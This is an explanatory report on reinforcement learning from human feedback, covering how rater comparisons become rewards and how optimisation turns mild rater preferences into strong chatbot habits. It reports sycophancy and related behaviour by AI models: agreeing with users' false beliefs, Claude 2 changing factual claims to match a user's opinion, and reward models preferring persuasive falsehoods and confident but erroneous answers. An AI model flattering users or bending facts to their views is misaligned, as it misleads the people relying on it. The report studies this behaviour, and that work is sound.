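# How training on human ratings makes chatbots appealing, and what it does to their power to persuade

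## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce responses that people rate highly. Raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that the second model predicts raters will prefer. Engineers turned to this method for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, no program can check directly whether a letter of condolence is good, but most people can pick the better of two.

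A response can win such a comparison because it is correct or because it is pleasant to read, and the resulting score does not separate the two. This is why there is interest in what else the training instils. Persuasion means using messages to change what someone believes or intends to do. Rapport is a user's sense of being understood by a chatbot and at ease with it. Sycophancy means praising the user, or affirming a view they state or imply, when accuracy or sound judgement does not support doing so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition, agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals, which can be measured as a rate. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) argues from rhetorical theory, without an experiment, that RLHF makes models more persuasive.

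### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by training on an enormous amount of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open models, gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

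Everything that happens between those two models is called post-training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now only in the responses, so it practises answering prompts rather than writing them.

Imitation shows the model one answer per prompt, but not which of two decent answers is better or what to avoid. Comparisons show both, and they are easier to collect because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

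### One question, two answers

Lambert compares two possible answers to a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer answer acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests practising once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting. The advice is nearly the same. Suppose a rater reads both and picks the warmer one.

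That pick becomes a single row of data containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the warm answer. In early work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which response they preferred. The row also omits the rater's reason, which may have been the sympathy or the tip about choosing the main points. The two answers may both be wrong, and the comparison still counts.

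The reward model turns rows like this one into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered so that it outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. If the reward model starts out scoring the two presentation answers equally, the update raises the warm one's score and lowers the blunt one's. After training on tens of thousands of rows, the reward model can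 score responses that no person has rated.

Two features of the formula matter later. First, it uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Second, it puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale for all raters. If 73 raters in 100 like the warm answer and 27 find it cloying, the reward model gives the warm answer a reward 1 higher, exactly as it would if every rater mildly preferred warmth and chose the warm answer 73% of the time.

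### Training the chatbot against the score

In the last step of the classic pipeline, the chatbot writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Then the cycle repeats.

Run without restraint, this would go wrong fairly quickly. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and hard optimisation tends to find whatever it happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, meaning the model's distribution of responses before reward optimisation. (In this pipeline the base policy is the fine-tuned model. Many authors use the similar phrase "base model" for the raw text predictor.) In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt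 x,

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more.

This problem has an exact solution on paper:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

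The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards high-reward responses.

In this report, a larger β always means more pressure, but many papers use β for the inverse quantity. Lambert, for instance, multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

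To illustrate the solution with invented numbers, suppose that before optimisation the chatbot gives the panicking user the blunt answer 70% of the time and the warm answer 30% of the time, and that the warm answer's reward is 1 higher.

| β | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 90% |

Only the optimization pressure changes from row to row, while the raters stay the same. As the pressure increases, a moderate preference among the raters can become something the model does almost every time.

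Under the same formula, a response with a base probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, and a very rare one stays rare unless its reward lead is large relative to β. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries, with a lead of 1 over all its rivals, rises at β = 1 to fewer than three in 10,000. Reinforcement learning therefore largely shifts probability among responses the model could already produce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that success depends on whether the model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. They worked in a simplified setting with rewards that a program can check, so their result applies to human ratings only by analogy. Lambert also describes post-training as drawing out what the text predictor already contains, but he expects that description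 to hold only for light training recipes, not for the enormous reinforcement learning runs behind the newest models.

In practice, training also only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues note that the common algorithms come close to it when developers run them nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network.

### Other ways to use preferences

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. N sets the strength of optimization, as β did in training. With the presentation question and four drafts, the chance that at least one draft is warm is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which matches the result of training at β = 2. With sixteen drafts it exceeds 99%. Researchers like to use the method for experiments because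 it involves no training run that could go wrong. Some, including Shapira and colleagues, also call it rejection sampling. Lambert uses that name only for a procedure with one more step, in which developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring drafts.

Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, drops the separate reward model instead. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

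r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. It cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between rewards. This leaves an expression for the rater's choice in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities. Developers can then train directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the base policy and the rejected one less so by comparison. This method is much cheaper and easier to get working than full reinforcement learning, though Lambert cites several comparisons in which full reinforcement learning did slightly better. The simpler method does less to prevent side effects than one might hope, because the data and the goal are the same. If raters favoured warmth for its own sake, the chatbot can still learn that preference.

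A third way to cut costs is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater and judges which response is better. The best-known early case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022. The developers wrote a list of principles, had a model decide which of two answers better fitted a given principle, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are consistent but systematically biased. Studies have found AI judges preferring longer answers and answers that resemble their own. A judge model has usually been through post-training itself, so it may also pass human raters' tastes on to the new model.

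### Who the raters are and what they see

Most hired raters are crowd workers or contractors supplied by specialist data vendors. By Lambert's account, a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer supplies long instructions on what counts as a better answer. Lodoen and Orchard cite earlier research reporting that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers and that Anthropic's were largely white. Their review also gives agreement rates of 76% among OpenAI's raters, who had been screened for agreement, and 63% among Anthropic's, who had been selected for writing skill. Two competent people comparing the same two answers therefore disagree perhaps a quarter to a third of the time, and the reward model has to combine these conflicting judgments into a single scale.

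The rater typically sees the conversation so far and two candidate replies, and judges them against criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The judgement usually concerns only the final reply. The rater doesn't find out whether the advice worked, or whether the user came back the following week with the same problem. In the standard training set-up, the prompt comes from a dataset and the model receives its reward immediately after one response, which ends the episode, although developers can model longer conversations. So the later consequences of an answer affect the reward only as far as a rater can guess them from the text.

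Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies, a question he traces to the researcher John Schulman. Someone who has just voiced an opinion may not be the best judge of an answer that disputes it. But it is hard to carry on a live conversation while someone else picks the replies.

Companies also collect feedback from their own users, who, unlike hired raters, wanted the answers they are judging. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each response.

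Outside researchers see little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both the complete human preference data and the methods they used to collect it.

### From 2017 to the present

The modern work began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of Atari play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, already using a learned reward and a KL penalty, and to summarisation in 2020. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-step process of fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Its training data was small by current standards: roughly 10,000 example responses, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage. Later that year OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods but slightly different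 data collection.

RLHF is now one of several methods used to train chatbots. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning teaches format, while preference training teaches style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check results, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million example responses, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run on some 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead used checkable problems for most of the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It added preference-based reward models at the end, alongside more checkable problems.

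OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest first-hand description of how a commercial chatbot is trained. The company fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. These signals are meant to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, as the company found when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic.

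*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model family, describes a further departure from the 2022 recipe. The developers first train specialist models for different domains, then train a final model to match them. Where a task is easy to verify, simple rules or test cases supply the reward. For other tasks, a generative reward model replaces the conventional kind, which outputs a single learned score. The generative model reasons in text before judging a response using rubrics, and the network being trained also serves as this reward model. The developers claim better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations.

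A rubric is a list of written criteria, often made for one particular prompt, and it can cover matters of taste as easily as matters of fact. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response lists exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, and another is that it uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity. A developer can thus remove the reward model trained on human ratings and still reward engaging prose by making it an explicit criterion.

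Companies still use human ratings. NVIDIA has combined purchased human comparisons with AI judgements in its Nemotron models, and according to Lambert, leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They do not publish the proportions of human and AI feedback they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current chatbot's manner comes from hired raters, from users' clicks or from written rules.

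## Which qualities do raters reward, and why does that make a chatbot more usable?

A raw text predictor is awkward to use because it continues documents, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. On the web, a question may be followed by more questions in a list, or by a longer description of the problem in a forum post, and the predictor can produce either. Its tone also varies, because it imitates whatever kind of writing the prompt resembles.

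People who used OpenAI's GPT-3 in its first years learned to write their requests as patterns for the model to continue. They typed a few sample questions with good answers, then added the real question at the end, a technique researchers call few-shot prompting. Finding an opening that worked took some skill. For one of the comparisons in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for good openings, and the team used the one its reward model scored highest.

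### How comparisons teach a model to follow instructions

Suppose someone asks for two paragraphs on inflation that a ten-year-old could follow. One draft runs to five paragraphs and brings in the money supply. The other has two short paragraphs about the price of sweets, and most raters will pick it. The record of that choice doesn't include their reason, but the reward model trains on thousands of choices about unrelated topics. A preference for drafts about sweets does not help predict those other choices, but a preference for drafts that do what the prompt asked, at the level it asked for, helps predict many of them.

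Raters also reward layout and tone. They tend to prefer numbered steps to a solid block of text when the user wants a recipe, and an even, courteous voice to one that switches between the styles of an encyclopedia and a forum argument. Reinforcement learning then makes these habits the default, so the user no longer needs the sample questions.

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on a public test page. Close to half were requests to write something, and another 11% were requests for ideas. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which designers of public benchmarks favour because a program can mark the answers.

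When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When the researchers gave GPT-3 their best opening prompt, the figure was 71%, give or take 4. Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Part of this gain came from an earlier training step, in which the model imitated example responses. But raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through only that step, so the later training on raters' comparisons also added a good deal.

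The raters also marked specific faults. InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and it missed the task altogether less often. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But training made it somewhat less accurate on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back in. It also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions or accepted a false premise.

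To check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of the 40 people who produced its training data, the researchers hired other raters who had produced none. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. Both groups came from the same vendors, so the check is better at ruling out individual quirks than tastes that contractors in general may share.

### The earlier work on summaries

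OpenAI researchers had already found a similar gain on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and optimised summarisation models against it. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

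Raters who scored qualities separately found the feedback-trained models better on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary keeps. In one post, a nervous young man asked for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The imitating model's summary left out his nerves and the fact that it was his first date. The feedback-trained model's summary included both, but it was slightly longer and ended with an unnecessary thank-you.

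The extra length accounted for some of the improvement, but not most of it. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model over the authors' summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over the version trained only to imitate.

Raters' preferences also depend on how closely researchers supervise them. In an earlier summarisation project, raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

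### Agreement with the user

To find out what else wins comparisons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, went back to human choices that Anthropic had collected to train its models to be helpful. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 qualities. It answered questions such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic, more authoritative, or more in agreement with the user's beliefs, and it could also declare a tie. Each quality then became a number φ, equal to +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers fitted this formula to the choices that people had actually made:

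P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃]))

It is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum replacing the difference in reward. A quality's weight, α, measures how much that quality matters when raters choose between two answers that are otherwise equal.

The fitted formula, which used a short list of named qualities, predicted 71.3% of the choices in a set held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data did only slightly better, at about 72%. No single quality dominated, and the strongest each raised the chance that a rater picked an answer from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest, though truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. Matching the user stayed near the top of the list when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one quality at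 a time, but an authoritative manner sometimes ranked higher.

Six points is a modest effect, equivalent to a reward difference of 0.24, but such differences add up. If four qualities of that strength all favoured one answer, it would have a 72% chance of being preferred. Training the chatbot to maximise reward then multiplies whatever difference the reward model has learned.

"Matching the user" is also a broader category than sycophancy. GPT-4's question covered preferences as well as beliefs, so a vegetarian recipe for someone who asked for one counts as a match. The formula compares answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful, but the six points still reflect both flattery and ordinary attentiveness.

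Sharma and colleagues also measured what happened to sycophancy as optimisation against such a reward model proceeded. They used three measures:

- Feedback sycophancy is the tendency to judge a text more favourably when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is the shift in accuracy when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is the tendency to repeat a user's mistake, in this case the wrong poet's name on a famous poem, without correcting it.

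The results were mixed. Best-of-N selection from up to 32 drafts, using the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a separate training run against another reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend. Because mimicry fell, rose or stayed roughly level depending on the reward model and optimisation method, it is hard to claim that preference training consistently increases sycophancy.

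The researchers also added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers regardless of the user's own views, and had the same reward model score the drafts again. With this preface, the model picked consistently less sycophantic answers, so without it the model had been passing over less sycophantic drafts.

Some sycophancy was already present before the reinforcement learning began, and newer work supports this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 saved versions of open models from five families. They found that abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every post-trained version. Some of those post-trained versions had learned only from example responses, so training on comparisons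 between responses can't be the whole cause.

### Confidence and length

The authoritative manner that raters rewarded in Sharma and colleagues' analysis also hides mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound cautious and unsure in some versions and authoritative and persuasive in others. One group of raters looked for errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third judged how assertive the text was. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves.

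| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, by the raters' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the text became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer, even though the raters had been told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' 300 checks covered five versions of the instructions, or about 60 responses each, so their percentages are rough, but the gap in the bottom row is far too wide to be due to chance.

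More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether raters liked assertive answers or merely thought that good answers sounded assertive. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker still. For a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without RLHF. But the models also differed in other ways, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

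Length is easier to study because a program can measure it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences about dialogues. In the human-rated set, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet after training the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

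To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the total improvement remained for the human-rated questions, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers, which had started out near the maximum length.

The researchers then dropped the learned reward and rewarded the model only for coming close to a target length. On the human-rated questions, this model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model with the full reward, and the results on the other two sets were just as close. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and such judges may favour longer answers. But greater length was not enough to win. When the researchers simply took the longest of eight drafts, the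 answers were even longer but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented the model from padding its answers with repetition and so pushed it towards more descriptive prose.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer data show the same biases, often in a mild form. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on which response people chose.

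A reward model can exaggerate a mild preference or add one that people do not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people and four reward models judged responses that researchers had altered to contain more of one feature. The reward models' choices differed most from people's on vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least on clear structure, by about 15%. They also differed substantially on length and sycophancy, although people and reward models favoured agreeable answers to a similar degree. Language models acting as judges favoured vague and sycophantic answers more than people did, which matters for companies that replace raters with AI feedback. A chatbot may therefore use a lot of jargon because its reward model favours it rather than because people like it.

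Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, which developers often don't think to cover in the criteria they give raters. He also lists prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has a disproportionate effect on the rater's choice.

### Rankings that correct for style

Style affects ratings enough to change public chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a site founded by academic researchers, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site then ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Critics complained that the voters were too easy to please. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do better there.

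Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that the site's research group LMSYS (2024) published, separated the two influences by adding a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s_A − s_B + γ × (difference in style)]))

Here s is a model's underlying strength and γ is how much voters reward style. The real calculation gives separate weights to four measures of style: the answer's length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items it contains. After estimating these weights, it ranks the models by s, as if they had all written in the same style.

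The correction changed the ranking. The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. On the site's harder prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with OpenAI's best model and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. A newer ranking, in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for length and formatting, and also for loading time, which has nothing to do with the text.

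These corrections cover only what a program can count, so the four Arena measures leave out confident tone and agreement with the voter. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, warns that longer, more confident, more conversational or emoji-filled answers may win votes even when the information is no better, but it gives no measurement of this. A statistical correction can also remove too much. If a model writes longer answers because it has more to say, the formula treats part of that merit as style.

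Voters do not always prefer the more heavily formatted answer, either. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched 140,000 Arena votes for cases in which people had rejected an answer at least 30% longer than its rival and at least as heavily formatted. It turned these cases into a test of whether reward models can agree with voters when length and formatting favor the rejected answer.

### Useful, usually useful, or only pleasing

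Some of the qualities that raters reward, such as following instructions and formatting text clearly, are useful in themselves. Training works as intended when it strengthens them. For example, a person who asks for two paragraphs gets two, and a cook can easily find her place in a numbered recipe.

Length and confidence are different, because they are valuable for what they usually accompany. Longer summaries tend to cover more of the original, and people who know a subject tend to speak about it with assurance, so a rater with only a few minutes can reasonably take both as signs of quality. Rewarding these signs in training causes problems, because a model can write more without adding information and sound sure without being right. Removing the reward for length has drawbacks too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, two ways of doing so made reward models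 worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Raters reward explanation as well as length and confidence. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, then used the Claude 2 reward model to compare an answer that persuasively agreed with the user and one that corrected them. The persuasive falsehood scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. Still, the reward model responded strongly to the presence of reasons and much less reliably to their soundness.

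Agreeing with a mistaken user or praising weak work does nothing for the user beyond the pleasure of reading it. But agreement is correct when the user is right, and reassurance may be what a panicking speaker needs before a presentation. A reward model that gives agreement a fixed bonus does so whether or not the agreement helps the user.

### Is a pleasing style a fault at all?

One reasonable objection is that people are entitled to want pleasant answers. They choose novels, teachers and doctors partly for their manner, and most readers value a clear, friendly reply more than the same facts in a dull block of text. Li and colleagues do not dismiss style either, and present their correction as a way to see the effects of style and content separately. Researchers may also be too quick to decide on the user's behalf what counts as flattery. In their review of the field, *Sycophancy Claims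 about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out that current studies of sycophancy do not examine how people perceive the responses.

The objection seems right for format and for much of tone. Someone who prefers a numbered list will still prefer it after learning that the list influenced them. The objection is weaker when people would change their choice after learning what they had missed. Hosking and colleagues' raters were looking for errors but missed most of those in the assertive answers, and it is hard to believe they would have defended the result as a matter of taste.

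Sharma and colleagues give an example in which Claude 2 changed its factual claims, as well as its tone, to match the user's opinion. They showed it a short argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user claimed to like the argument, Claude 2 called the premise about sunlight accurate. When the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix of visible wavelengths. Users might well want a kinder review of an argument they like, but few would want the facts in the review to depend on their opinion.

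## How does a small preference among raters become a strong habit in the model?

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a colleague and asks whether they were right to send an angry email. Before reward optimisation, 20% of the chatbot's answers are validating, meaning they call the user's reaction justified, and the other 80% give a plainer assessment. Raters who compare one answer of each kind mildly prefer the validating one, picking it 60% of the time.

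The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 60% into a reward gap, the difference in average reward between responses with a feature and responses without it. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If all validating answers have one reward and all plain answers have another, training multiplies the odds of a validating answer by 1.5 for each unit of β, the optimisation pressure. Those odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25.

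| Optimisation | Share of validating answers |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 20% |
| Training at β = 1 | 27% |
| Training at β = 5 | 65% |
| Training at β = 10 | 94% |
| Best-of-10 selection, if validating answers always score higher | 89% |

The training objective is average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and no term in it targets 60%. Each extra validating answer adds the same 0.405 in reward. At β = 10, raising the share of validating answers from 20% to 94% adds 0.30 to the average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.13, so the change improves the objective. At β = 1, the penalty for the same change would be 1.28, which exceeds the gain in reward, so training stops at 27%.

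How often the base model gives each answer also matters, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows. At β = 1, the trained model's odds match the raters' odds only if the base model gives both answers equally often. With the same raters, a model that gives the preferred answer 20% of the time before training gives it 27% of the time afterward, while one that starts at 80% reaches 86%. Using another measure of distance in place of KL does not remove this distortion.

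Unlike training, best-of-10 selection uses only the order of the scores. The 89% is the chance that at least one of ten drafts is validating, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, and it would be the same if the reward gap were a hundredth of the size. But this figure holds only if every validating answer outscores every plain one, which is unrealistic. If the rewards in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 0.405 apart, best-of-10 selection raises the share only to about 31%. The shares for training stay the same, provided the rewards are equally spread out in both groups.

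### When optimisation makes a behaviour more common

Real rewards vary within each group, and not always equally. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a result that covers any pattern of rewards. Let g(x, y) be a number that records some behaviour in a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Under the exact solution to the training problem,

(average of g after training) − (average of g before) = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

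Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, exp(βr). Z is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance between the weight and the amount of the behaviour across the base policy's responses. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that responses with more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

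change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's share under the base policy, m₁ is the average weight of responses that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the email example at β = 5, if plain answers have a reward of 0, then m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.32. The share rises by 0.16 × 6.59 / 2.32, or 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%, as in the table.

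If the model never agrees with the false belief, the factor p(1 − p) is zero and no reward gap can make it start agreeing. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is close to this case. But a small chance of agreement can still grow. With the same reward gap of 0.405, the probability of a validating answer rises from 1% to 7% at β = 5 and to 37% at β = 10.

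When optimisation is weak, a simpler test is enough, because agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. In the email example at β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 6.5 points, and the exact figure is 7.3.

Under strong optimisation, the best-scoring answers can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 corrections have a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement rises to 70% at β = 1 but falls to 20% at β = 3, because the model then gives the high-reward correction most of the time. A few exceptionally appealing agreeing answers can likewise outweigh many decent corrections. The average reward gap is therefore not enough to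 predict the effect of heavy training.

Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N selection, using each response's rank in place of its reward. A response that outscores a fraction U of the base policy's responses has a weight of U^(N − 1). With ten drafts, a response at the midpoint has a weight of 0.002 and one at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.63, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what the top-scoring drafts are like.

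### Why a majority of raters is not enough

The reward gap comes only from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. A comparison between two agreeing answers cannot change the reward for agreeing answers relative to correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one.

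Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine validating answers in ten each win 60% of their comparisons with plain answers, while the tenth, which endorses something reckless, wins only 1%. Raters still choose the validating answer in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.405 for the ordinary validating answers and −4.6 for the reckless one, so the average is −0.09. The plain answers therefore get a higher reward on average, despite winning fewer comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however often the agreeing answer wins on average, as long as it sometimes loses.

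This gives less protection than it may seem to. In the example, validation becomes less common only while β is below about 0.1. Above that, training has removed most of the reckless answers, and the ordinary validating ones become more common. At β = 1, validation has risen from 20% to 25%.

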